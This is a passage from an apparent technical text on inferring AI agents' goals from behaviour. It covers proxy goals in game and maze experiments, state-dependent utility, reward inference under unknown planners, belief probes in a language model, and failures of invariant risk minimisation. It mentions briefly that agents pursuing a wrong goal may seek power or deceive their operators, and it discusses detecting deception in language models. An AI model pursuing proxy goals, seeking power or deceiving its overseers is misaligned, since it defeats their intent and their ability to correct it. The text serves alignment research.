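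The result is most worrying where people cannot check the answers. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the labels fit both the goal of reporting whether the code is correct and the goal of reporting what the engineer would think. The two goals lead to different answers when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

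They also show that removing the ambiguity can make matters worse. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then, under some technical conditions, every optimal agent will report what the engineer would think. The two goals now lead to different behaviour during training, but the feedback rewards the wrong one. To teach the intended goal, a designer needs to give correct feedback in situations where that goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour.

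### Rivals whose relation to the goal never changes

A proxy can pass ICP and IRM without coinciding with the goal in every situation. Zhou and colleagues analyse a model in which the outcome $Y$ depends on invariant features, while the spurious features $X_{\mathrm{sp}}$ depend on the outcome:

$$X_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\,Y + \text{noise}$$

The parameter $\mu^{(e)}$, a number or list of numbers, sets the strength of the spurious relation in environment $e$. If it is the same in every environment, then in this model the joint distribution of the features and the outcome is also the same. Every selection of features then has a stable relation to the outcome and passes the test. The invariant features cannot be identified from any amount of data, because more data only improve the estimate of the one distribution that all the environments share.

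Suppose the coin lies beside the wall in 85% of levels in every environment of the coin game, and the agent always goes to the coin. The coin then predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, and the wall predicts it 85% of the time. These rates are the same in every environment, so comparing environments cannot rule out either as the goal. An observer can still tell them apart using the other 15% of levels, but that evidence comes from predictive accuracy, not invariance.

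Zhou and colleagues point out that environments may differ greatly in one spurious feature while barely differing in another, so a thousand levels that vary only the sky and ground texture can't show whether the agent's goal is to reach the wall. To guarantee that every spurious feature is exposed, they use a condition that requires at least one more environment than the number of independent directions in which the spurious features can vary. Ten such directions would require 11 environments, although fewer can be enough when the spurious features have a simpler structure.

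In simulations, they also tested how diversity among environments affected the proportion of truly invariant features that a method selected. It selected 20% of them when the spurious relations hardly differed between environments, and all of them when they differed substantially. In their standard set-up, with four invariant features among 20, choosing at random would also find 20% on average.

### When the goals differ in a few levels

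If two goals differ in even a small proportion of levels, an observer will eventually see a difference. Suppose they recommend different behaviour in 1% of levels. The chance of seeing no such level among $n$ independent ones is $0.99^n$, so for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the observer needs

$$1 - 0.99^n \ge 0.95, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means 299 levels. If the goals differ in one level in a thousand, the number rises to 2,995. The number of levels needed is roughly three divided by the proportion in which the goals differ.

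Random sampling of this kind doesn't require the observer to have thought of the rival goal. If the agent misses the coin, the observer will notice even without having considered the wall. However, the levels must come from a source in which the goals sometimes differ. The original generator always put the coin beside the wall, so no number of levels would have been enough. Watching 299 levels without seeing a difference supports only the claim that the goals differ in less than 1% of levels from the same source.

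One level may not settle the question if the agent makes mistakes. Suppose it goes to its goal 95% of the time and to the rival object 5%. Seeing it choose the coin once favours the coin as its goal by 19 to 1, and seeing it do so in two independent levels raises this to 361 to 1.

Training usually needs many more levels that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that a proportion $\alpha$ of training levels separate the goals. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it may accept this one whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 2%, for example, training can accept a policy that pursues a proxy that fails in 1% of levels.

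They tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left-hand corner, and the proxy was to go there. Agents given standard training pursued the proxy until it differed from the intended goal in about 10% of training levels. The threshold was similar in a maze with keys and chests. In the third maze, where the proxy was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found a large improvement in the coin game when they placed the coin at random in only 2% of training levels. In their own maze, agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region. The proportion needed therefore depends on the task and the proxy, and a designer can't work it out from the 299-level calculation.

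Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied methods that give extra training on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods train it on such levels more often. In the corner maze, all of the methods produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. If none of the original levels separate the goals, methods that only repeat or slightly alter existing levels cannot help unless the alterations can create levels that do.

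### Means that are useful everywhere

Some things help an agent reach its goal in every environment, so the agent pursues them as reliably as it pursues the goal. For example, a person who moves between cities might earn money in every city but spend it on different things in each. Earning money would then be the most constant part of their behaviour, even if they wanted money only for what it could buy.

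Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in the on-screen inventory.

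A goal of collecting keys alone would not explain why the agent opened chests. But a reward function that gives points for both keys and chests fits the training behaviour about as well as one that gives points only for chests. An agent with this rival goal values the means for its own sake as well as the end, and the goal can pass the test because keys were always useful in training.

More varied environments may not expose this kind of rival, because keys would still be useful in new mazes with plenty of chests. One remedy is to make the means useless, as Arghal and colleagues did when they gave their agent a key and no door. Another is to compare agents with different goals. If one agent's goal is chests, another's is exits and a third's is treasure, and all three collect keys, the keys are more likely to be a means, because they are useful for all three goals.

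This matters for judging whether an AI system is dangerous. Langosco and colleagues warn that systems competently pursuing a wrong goal may tend to seek power or deceive their operators because this helps them achieve it. Seeing a system acquire resources in every environment would be a reason for concern, but it would reveal little about the system's final goal, since resources are useful for almost any goal.

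### Whether simplicity can break the tie

If several goals pass the test, the observer could choose the simplest. This would exclude contrived goals such as "get the coin until next Tuesday, then get the wall", which fits all the records up to Tuesday.

Bayes' rule shows what does the work in such a choice. If $\tau$ is the agent's recorded behaviour, the odds between the two goals after seeing it are

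$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{wall} \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid \text{coin})}{P(\tau \mid \text{wall})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{wall})}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how well the goals predict the behaviour, and the second is the *prior odds*, or how plausible the goals were beforehand. If the goals predict the same behaviour in every training level, the first fraction is always 1. An observer who begins by thinking the wall four times as likely as the coin will still think so after a million levels. A single level where the goals predict different behaviour could reverse this. If the agent goes to the coin, and this favours the coin by 19 to 1 as in the earlier example, the odds become 19 to 4 in favour of the coin.

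Simplicity affects the prior odds. One common rule halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it, so a goal whose description is ten digits shorter than another's starts out 1,024 times as likely. The observer may be right to prefer the simpler goal, but that preference comes from the prior, not from the goal's invariance across the training environments.

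When the question is which goal the agent has, the observer's prior should also reflect which goals this kind of learner tends to acquire. A prior that favours simple goals might then have given the right answer in the coin game, where Langosco and colleagues thought "move right" was easier for the agent to learn than "get the coin". That answer would have disappointed a designer who hoped the agent had learned the intended goal, since simplicity favours the intended goal only when it is the simpler one for the learner.

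People may also misjudge what a learner finds simple. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, so it favoured colour over shape. But in Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour. An observer who assumed that one of these features was always simpler would have been wrong about one group of agents. Experiments on how particular learners generalise can provide a better prior, although Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

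The calculation also takes the agent's beliefs and planner as given. Without that assumption, there are more rival goals, because the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of world model and goal (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

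## Separating the goal from beliefs and from planning errors

The invariance test relies on goals staying fixed while beliefs adapt to evidence. But an agent may bring the same prior beliefs to every environment, and it may plan the same way everywhere and so repeat the same mistakes. The methods for recovering a reward avoided this problem by assuming that the observer knows what the agent believes and how it chooses. Without that knowledge, a constant pattern in the agent's behaviour could come from its goal, its prior or its planner.

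### A prior that looks like a preference

Suppose an experimenter hides a prize on the left or right side of a room, and an agent can search only one side. Agent A thinks the prize is four times as likely to be on the left as on the right, and values it equally on either side. Agent B thinks the two sides are equally likely, but values a prize on the left four times as much as one on the right.

In each environment the agents see a clue. The clue's *likelihood ratio*, $L$, is its probability if the prize is on the left divided by its probability if the prize is on the right. By Bayes' rule, each agent multiplies its prior odds by $L$. It then goes left if these odds, multiplied by the relative value of the left prize, come to more than 1:

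$$\text{A: } (4 \times L) \times 1 = 4L, \qquad \text{B: } (1 \times L) \times 4 = 4L$$

Both agents go left whenever $L$ is greater than 1/4, so they act alike however the evidence varies. Changing the prizes doesn't distinguish them either. If the experimenter doubles the left prize's value to each agent, both numbers become $8L$. The factor of 4 is constant in both agents, but it is part of A's beliefs and part of B's goal.

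A lottery can separate A and B if both believe its stated odds. Suppose a machine places the prize on the left with probability 1/3 and on the right with probability 2/3, so the odds of left to right are 1:2. The calculation gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5$ for A, which goes right, and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2$ for B, which goes left. By varying the odds, the experimenter could also measure how much each agent prefers the left prize, since A would change sides at even odds and B at 1:4.

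This works only if the agents replace their priors with the stated odds. If they treat the announcement as one more clue, with $L = 1/2$, both calculations give 2 and both agents go left. The experimenter therefore has to know what the agents believe about the lottery to learn what they want.

Entropy-regularised agents could reveal more, because their choices also reflect how much better one option is than the other. Suppose the bonus for variety has a weight of 1, and a prize is worth 1 to A on either side, but 1.6 to B on the left and 0.4 on the right. With an uninformative clue ($L = 1$), going left has an expected advantage of 0.6 for both agents, and both go left 65% of the time. With a clue that strongly favours the right ($L = 1/16$), A goes left 35% of the time and B 43%. But the observer can't interpret these frequencies without knowing how the agents' planners turn differences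 in value into choices.

### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, where a state is one of the ways the world might turn out. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they act as though they were maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, points out that the probabilities are unique only by convention, because Savage assumed that a given payoff has the same utility in every state. If $\pi(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u(x)$ is the utility of payoff $x$, then any positive, bounded function $k(s)$ gives another description of the same preferences:

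$$\hat{u}(x, s) = \frac{u(x)}{k(s)}, \qquad \hat{\pi}(s) = \frac{\pi(s)\,k(s)}{\sum_{s'} \pi(s')\,k(s')}$$

Multiplying the probability by the utility cancels $k(s)$ and leaves a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking of options. Setting $k$ to 1/4 for the left and 1 for the right turns agent A into agent B. In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made the related argument that the probability is unique only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant.

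The problem matters to anyone who wants to use bets to find out what an expert thinks. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) imagines a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election, but also thinks the result would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter afterwards. The expert therefore has no reason to bet on that candidate. Someone who took the expert's bets as a forecast would wrongly conclude that the expert expects the candidate to lose.

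In another of Baccelli's examples, a surgeon thinks there is a one in three chance that an operation will kill his wife. If she dies, he will give up all worldly concerns and prefer less money to more. Someone using Savage's method would infer from his bets that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event.

Karni's definition of a Bayesian decision-maker includes the principle that information affects beliefs but not tastes. The invariance test relies on this contrast, but A and B both satisfy the principle, so it can't separate them by itself. Karni shows that, under some further axioms, the probabilities are unique if the agent's actions can change the odds of the states, as diet and exercise change the risk of a heart attack. The experimenter could therefore separate A and B by letting them pay to have the prize moved to the left, and then letting them collect it wherever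 it is. Only B would have a reason to pay. A rain-making machine would separate the two farmers in the earlier example in the same way.

Another solution, like the believed lottery, uses stated probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, describe a football fan deciding whether to go to the stadium or watch the game on television. The fan can say which they would choose if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain, whatever they now believe about the weather. The fan must also compare situations in different states, such as watching in the stadium in the rain and watching at home in sunshine. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing this choice.

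What an observer can learn from hypothetical questions depends on how they are set up. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, an extended version of Karni and Schmeidler's method guarantees a unique answer, but a later method that relies on one arbitrarily chosen set of probabilities does not. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. If that is right, watching what an agent does will not always be enough, and the observer will sometimes have to ask it about situations it could never face.

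### Any reward function can fit any policy

Uncertainty about an agent's planner leaves its goal less constrained than uncertainty about its priors does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and wants to divide it into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. A pair fits the policy if $p(R) = \pi$. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. This follows immediately, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$.

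They also describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy but explain nothing about it. The table shows them for an agent that always goes to the coin.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for any other | It wants to make each move for its own sake |
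| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for any other | It dislikes each move it makes and always chooses the one it dislikes most |

A fourth rival comes from reversing the sensible explanation. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with a reward function whatever $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

An agent that hates coins but always chooses the worst way to avoid them behaves exactly like one that loves coins and is good at getting them. This holds in every environment, including levels where the coin is far from the wall. Varying the environments can help show whether the agent's goal concerns the coin or the wall, but not whether the agent wants to get the coin or avoid it.

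Requiring one reward function for all environments excludes some degenerate pairs. The second and third planners in the table ignore where an action leads, so with either one, a single reward function can't explain an agent that turns left in one environment and right in another from the same state. The requirement doesn't exclude the reversed pair or the first planner, which can output whatever policy the observer has seen in each environment.

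Bayes' rule shows what is missing. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to average over the possible planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The behaviour does not determine $P(p)$, the prior probability of each planner, and not knowing it can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if an assistant tries to act on a person's behalf without any assumptions about the person's planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

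Preferring the simplest pair does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A program that produces the simplest pair fitting the policy needs only a short addition to compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function, and another to turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing both a planner and its reward function also takes only a short addition, so a pair and its reverse are about equally simple.

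They also argue that a reasonable account of a human being would be much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact strength of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions about rationality on which people disagree. This argument is a conjecture about humans. For an artificial agent with a simple goal and a good planner, the sensible pair might be as short as any other, but even if it were a few instructions shorter, that would be weak evidence for it. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair has the shortest description.

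### Assuming that the agent is roughly rational

Nobody seriously thinks a person who keeps collecting coins is trying to avoid them. We can exclude this reversed pair with the modest assumption that the agent is better at getting what it wants than at getting the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They observe that people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would determine the rest.

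Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated agents. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes only random errors can't rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the wrong bias may do worse. For example, an observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

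The simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven cells carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations or took long detours to avoid them, and some misjudged the risk of slipping into the wrong cell. There were 12 kinds of agent in all, including an optimal agent and a noisy version of each.

The researchers used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They could therefore adjust either the network or the reward function to match an agent's behaviour. They assumed that each agent planned the same way in similar environments. They compared several further assumptions, judging each inferred reward function by how much true reward an ideal planner would get by following it. They also tested how well each method predicted the agents' moves on new grids with the same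 rewards but with the walls moved.

| Method | Reward earned, average for all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Correct predictions on new grids, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume the agent is noisy but unbiased | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
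| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows that predicting behavior accurately in new environments does not guarantee that the inferred goal is correct. Without the initial assumption of near-optimality, the method predicted the optimal agent's moves on new grids better than any other method, but its reward function earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward for every kind of agent. This suggests that the network had learned to predict the agents' moves almost without using the inferred rewards.

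The two methods that learned the planner under a further assumption did better on average than those that assumed a planner, which supports the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. But the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the researchers replaced it with an almost exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, the reward earned for the optimal agent rose to 98.1%. The reward was between 87% and 99% for the biased agents without noise, although this planner modelled none of their biases, but it fell to 8.7% for two kinds of noisy agent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the practical answer probably lies between learning biases from data and building in known ones.

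Their assumption that an agent plans the same way everywhere is also strong, as they acknowledge, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task. Someone who plans well at chess may still underestimate how long a paper will take.

### When the goal is known but the world model is not

An observer who knows an agent's goal and can assume that it plans perfectly may still be uncertain about its world model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1, and aims for the best average outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each treatment in the training environment are correct.

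In the training environment, 40% of patients have the higher of two levels of blood pressure. The system is then deployed to patients who take a drug that gives everyone the higher level. Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had that level anyway. The training data don't show what happens to the other 60% at the higher level, so different world models can predict different outcomes for them. The table shows the proportion of patients who would have a good outcome according to two such models, calculated from the equations that Bellot and colleagues give.

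| Patients | World model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Either | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

A system with either model chooses treatment 1 in training. When patients take the drug, a system with the first model still chooses treatment 1, but a system with the second switches to treatment 0. An observer who saw the switch might conclude that the system's goal had changed or had always been wrong, when the system only had a different belief about the drug. World models that agree throughout training therefore create the same problem as goals that agree throughout training.

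The training data still limit what the system can believe. Among the 40% of patients who naturally have the higher blood pressure, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half. These patients contribute 0.4 to the expected outcome of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. For the other 60%, the system might believe anything from complete success to complete failure. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage must therefore lie between

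$$0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.4 + 0.6) - 0.2 = 0.8$$

Since this range includes both negative and positive numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. In the simplest case, an intervention fixes a variable at a value that already occurs in a proportion $q$ of training cases, whichever decision the system makes. Let $m_d$ be the average outcome of decision $d$ in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can be sure that the system will not choose $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

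$$q\,m_d - \left(q\,m_{d^*} + 1 - q\right) > 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad m_d - m_{d^*} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

In the medical example, $q$ is 0.4, so the outcomes would have to differ by more than 1.5, which is impossible on this scale. If $q$ were 0.9, a difference of just over 0.11 would be enough. An observer can therefore predict most about interventions that make an already common situation universal. This kind of prediction is impossible if the intervention produces a situation found in less than half of the training data. When the condition fails, there are two world models that both fit everything seen in training but lead to different decisions.

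Evidence from more environments can narrow the range. The range widens if the system's beliefs about the training environment are only roughly correct (to between −0.55 and 0.88 in one calculation). It also widens if the system has adopted a proxy for the intended outcome. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of cases where the true outcome is good, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to the intended one, the range is −1 to 1, and past behaviour gives no information about what the system will do.

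One reply is that an agent's capability limits which world models it can have. In 2024, Richens and Everitt argued that an agent that can do well across a wide enough range of environments must have learned an accurate causal model, one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. A medical system that always chose the better treatment for patients taking the drug could not believe the second model if the first were true. Bellot and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think that a world model can describe a capable AI system's behaviour.

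The argument works only if the observer knows the agent's utility, because inferring a belief from a choice requires knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. In the prize example, both agents switch sides when $L$ is 1/4. If the observer knows that an agent values both sides equally, they can infer prior odds of 4:1. If the agent instead values the left prize four times as much, the same switch implies even odds. An observer who knows neither the agent's values nor its prior can infer only that the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of values equals 4.

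Whether an agent does "well" also depends on the standard used to judge it. An agent that does well by the designer's standard in every relevant environment must do so even where a proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, so the argument is most informative about agents whose goals are least in doubt.

### Looking for beliefs inside the agent

If behaviour can't separate beliefs from goals, an observer could try to measure the beliefs another way. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer both from the movements of simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences among 24 places and might wrongly believe that some were closed. The simulator supplied the true beliefs and preferences as training labels. The researchers say they do not claim that behaviour alone could identify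 these beliefs and preferences, and that real records of human movement contain no such labels.

Their network looks for false beliefs by comparing a pedestrian's long-term habits with recent visits. If someone has stopped going to a café, this suggests that they believe it is closed. The inference is sound in the simulation because preferences never change there. If a real person had simply tired of the café, the network could mistake the change of taste for a false belief.

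Language models raise the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that when a model contradicts something it said in another context, the new prompt may have led it to lie, or may have changed its beliefs, in which case the contradiction is honest. They recommend placing the model in closely related scenarios designed to alter its beliefs and measuring how its actions change, but warn that the beliefs and goals of current language models may be underdetermined.

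Arghal and colleagues tried to read such beliefs from the internal activity of their grid-world model, GPT-OSS-20B, which could see the whole grid. They tested it on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with layouts ranging from no walls to a full maze. The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. These figures do not show whether its mistakes came from misreading the grid, planning badly or pursuing a different goal.

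To find out, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts what is in each cell from the model's internal activations. Its map was right for about 70% of cells. The map was vague about walls but usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, with an average error under two steps even on the largest grids. A simpler linear probe reached only 39.1% accuracy on 11 by 11 grids, against 75.7% for the main probe.

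The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on these maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The average ranged from 37.4% to 88.4% across grid sizes and wall densities. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an imprecise map of the grid.

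Some of these matches could be coincidences, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grids did. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced each blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. More moves counted as optimal when they allowed several candidate positions, but this would tend to happen even if the extra positions were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

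It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. The researchers altered its activations to match those for a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at the points where the probe worked had no effect. After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to decode.

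The researchers told the model which square to reach and judged its moves on the assumption that it was trying to get there, so the probe does not identify an unknown goal. Fixing the goal let them ask whether a false belief would explain a mistake. A move that made sense on neither the real grid nor the decoded one could result from a planning error, a fault in the probe or, as with the useless key, the model's attraction to something other than the goal square.

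## Training a reward model or policy to use only invariant features

The invariance test evaluates an existing agent. A designer can also train for invariance by penalising a learner for relying on any feature whose relation to the outcome differs between environments. The learner might be a policy or a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour and can supply the reward for training a policy.

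Training a reward model or policy to use only invariant features can fail in two ways. First, a predictor that relies on a proxy may satisfy IRM's criterion, which requires a single prediction rule to be best in every environment. Fixing this requires different environments or a further assumption. Second, the criterion may exclude the proxy, but the algorithm may enforce a weaker condition or fail to find the right predictor. A better algorithm may then be enough.

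### Turning the criterion into a penalty

Enforcing IRM's constraint exactly would mean finding the best rule for each environment again whenever the features change, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty in a method called IRMv1.

Penalizing the distance between the shared rule and each environment's own best rule misleads a learner that improves in small steps. In the paper's example, $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect, so the learner should discard $X_2$. Suppose it multiplies $X_2$ by a number $c$ before applying its rule, so that setting $c$ to zero discards $X_2$. When $c$ is tiny but not zero, each environment's best rule compensates with a huge multiplier. The distance therefore grows as $c$ approaches zero, but is zero when $c$ is exactly zero.

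Arjovsky and colleagues instead measured the slope of the error, meaning how quickly the error would change if the rule changed slightly. At the best rule, the slope is zero. This left a loophole, because a learner could shrink the slope without changing its predictions by making its features very small and the rule's multipliers very large. They closed it by fixing the rule as multiplication by 1, so that the output of $\Phi$ is itself the prediction:

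$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between invariance and accuracy. In each environment, the penalty is zero if multiplying every prediction by a number close to 1 leaves the error unchanged to first order. For squared error, this happens when $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$.

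In the example, a prediction $aX_1 + bX_2$ meets this condition if

$$\sigma^2\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2 = 0$$

This has to hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, which is possible only if $b = 0$ and the expression in brackets is also zero. Then $a$ is either 0 or 1. Since $a = 1$ gives the smaller error, a learner that met the condition exactly would predict $Y$ from its cause alone.

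In practice the training objective only adds a penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, for breaking the condition. Predicting $Y$ as $0.97X_2$ gives a total squared error of about 1.9 and a penalty of about 0.71, while predicting it as $X_1$ gives an error of 30 and no penalty. The objective is therefore lower for $X_1$ than for $0.97X_2$ only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 39.

### A proxy that passes the simplified check

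IRMv1 considers only changes that multiply all the predictions by one number. Full IRM allows any change to the rule, so it can exclude predictors that IRMv1 lets through. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) shows this with an example that resembles Coloured MNIST but has only two binary features.

The label, the shape and the colour are each $1$ or $-1$. The shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments. The colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Suppose the prediction is $a$ times the shape plus $b$ times the colour, and let $m$ be the average product of colour and label, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The condition for zero penalty is then

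$$a^2 + b^2 - 0.8a + m\,(1.6ab - b) = 0$$

A predictor that ignores colour meets the condition with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$. The condition also holds with $a = 0.625$ and $b \approx 0.331$, because the term containing $m$ disappears at that value of $a$. This second predictor uses colour and has a lower training error, so a learner with a very large $\lambda$ will choose it. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't change this, because they change only $m$.

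Full IRM would exclude this predictor. When the shape and colour are both 1, it predicts 0.956, while the average label is 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other. When the shape is 1 and the colour is $-1$, it predicts 0.294, while the averages are 0.385 and 0.500. A flexible rule would correct these two cases separately, and by different amounts in each environment. Rescaling the predictions can't make these corrections, because the first prediction is too high and the second too low, and their effects on the slope cancel.

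In a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, half the average squared error is 0.18 for full IRM, 0.30 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the simplified version. Kamath and colleagues also found that the learner relied more on colour as the weight on the penalty increased, although the penalty was meant to reduce that reliance. The criterion behind the penalty still gives the right answer in this case.

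Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to the condition $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. The two sides can be equal in every environment even if their value changes from one environment to another. They propose requiring instead that $\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$ be the same in every environment. In the two-feature example, this quantity is $0.8a + mb$, which is constant only if $b = 0$. Their method assumes that the labels occur in the same proportions in every environment, and its guarantee for linear problems requires more environments than spurious features.

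### How many environments the criterion needs

Many environments would be needed even without the simplified check. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the average values of $d_e$ spurious features depend on both the label and the environment. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective and not from small samples.

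In the linear case, with more than $d_e$ environments, where $d_e$ is the number of spurious features, every linear predictor that satisfies IRM provably uses only invariant features, apart from coincidences. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, a learner can usually find a combination of the spurious features that is equally reliable in all of them. Adding this combination to the invariant features lowers the error, so IRM selects a predictor that uses it.

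The table gives an example with two spurious features, each with random noise of variance 1. It shows each feature's average value when the label is 1. When the label is $-1$, the averages have the opposite sign.

| Environment | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each feature is more reliable in one of the first two environments than in the other, but their sum is equally reliable in both. A learner trained on those two can use the sum without violating IRM's constraint, but it will then make confident mistakes in the third environment. If it also trains on the third, the only weighted combination of the two features with the same average in all three environments is the one that gives both a weight of zero.

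Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM. If those features are informative enough, this predictor makes fewer errors in training than the best invariant predictor. They expect complex data such as images to have many more spurious dimensions than there are environments available.

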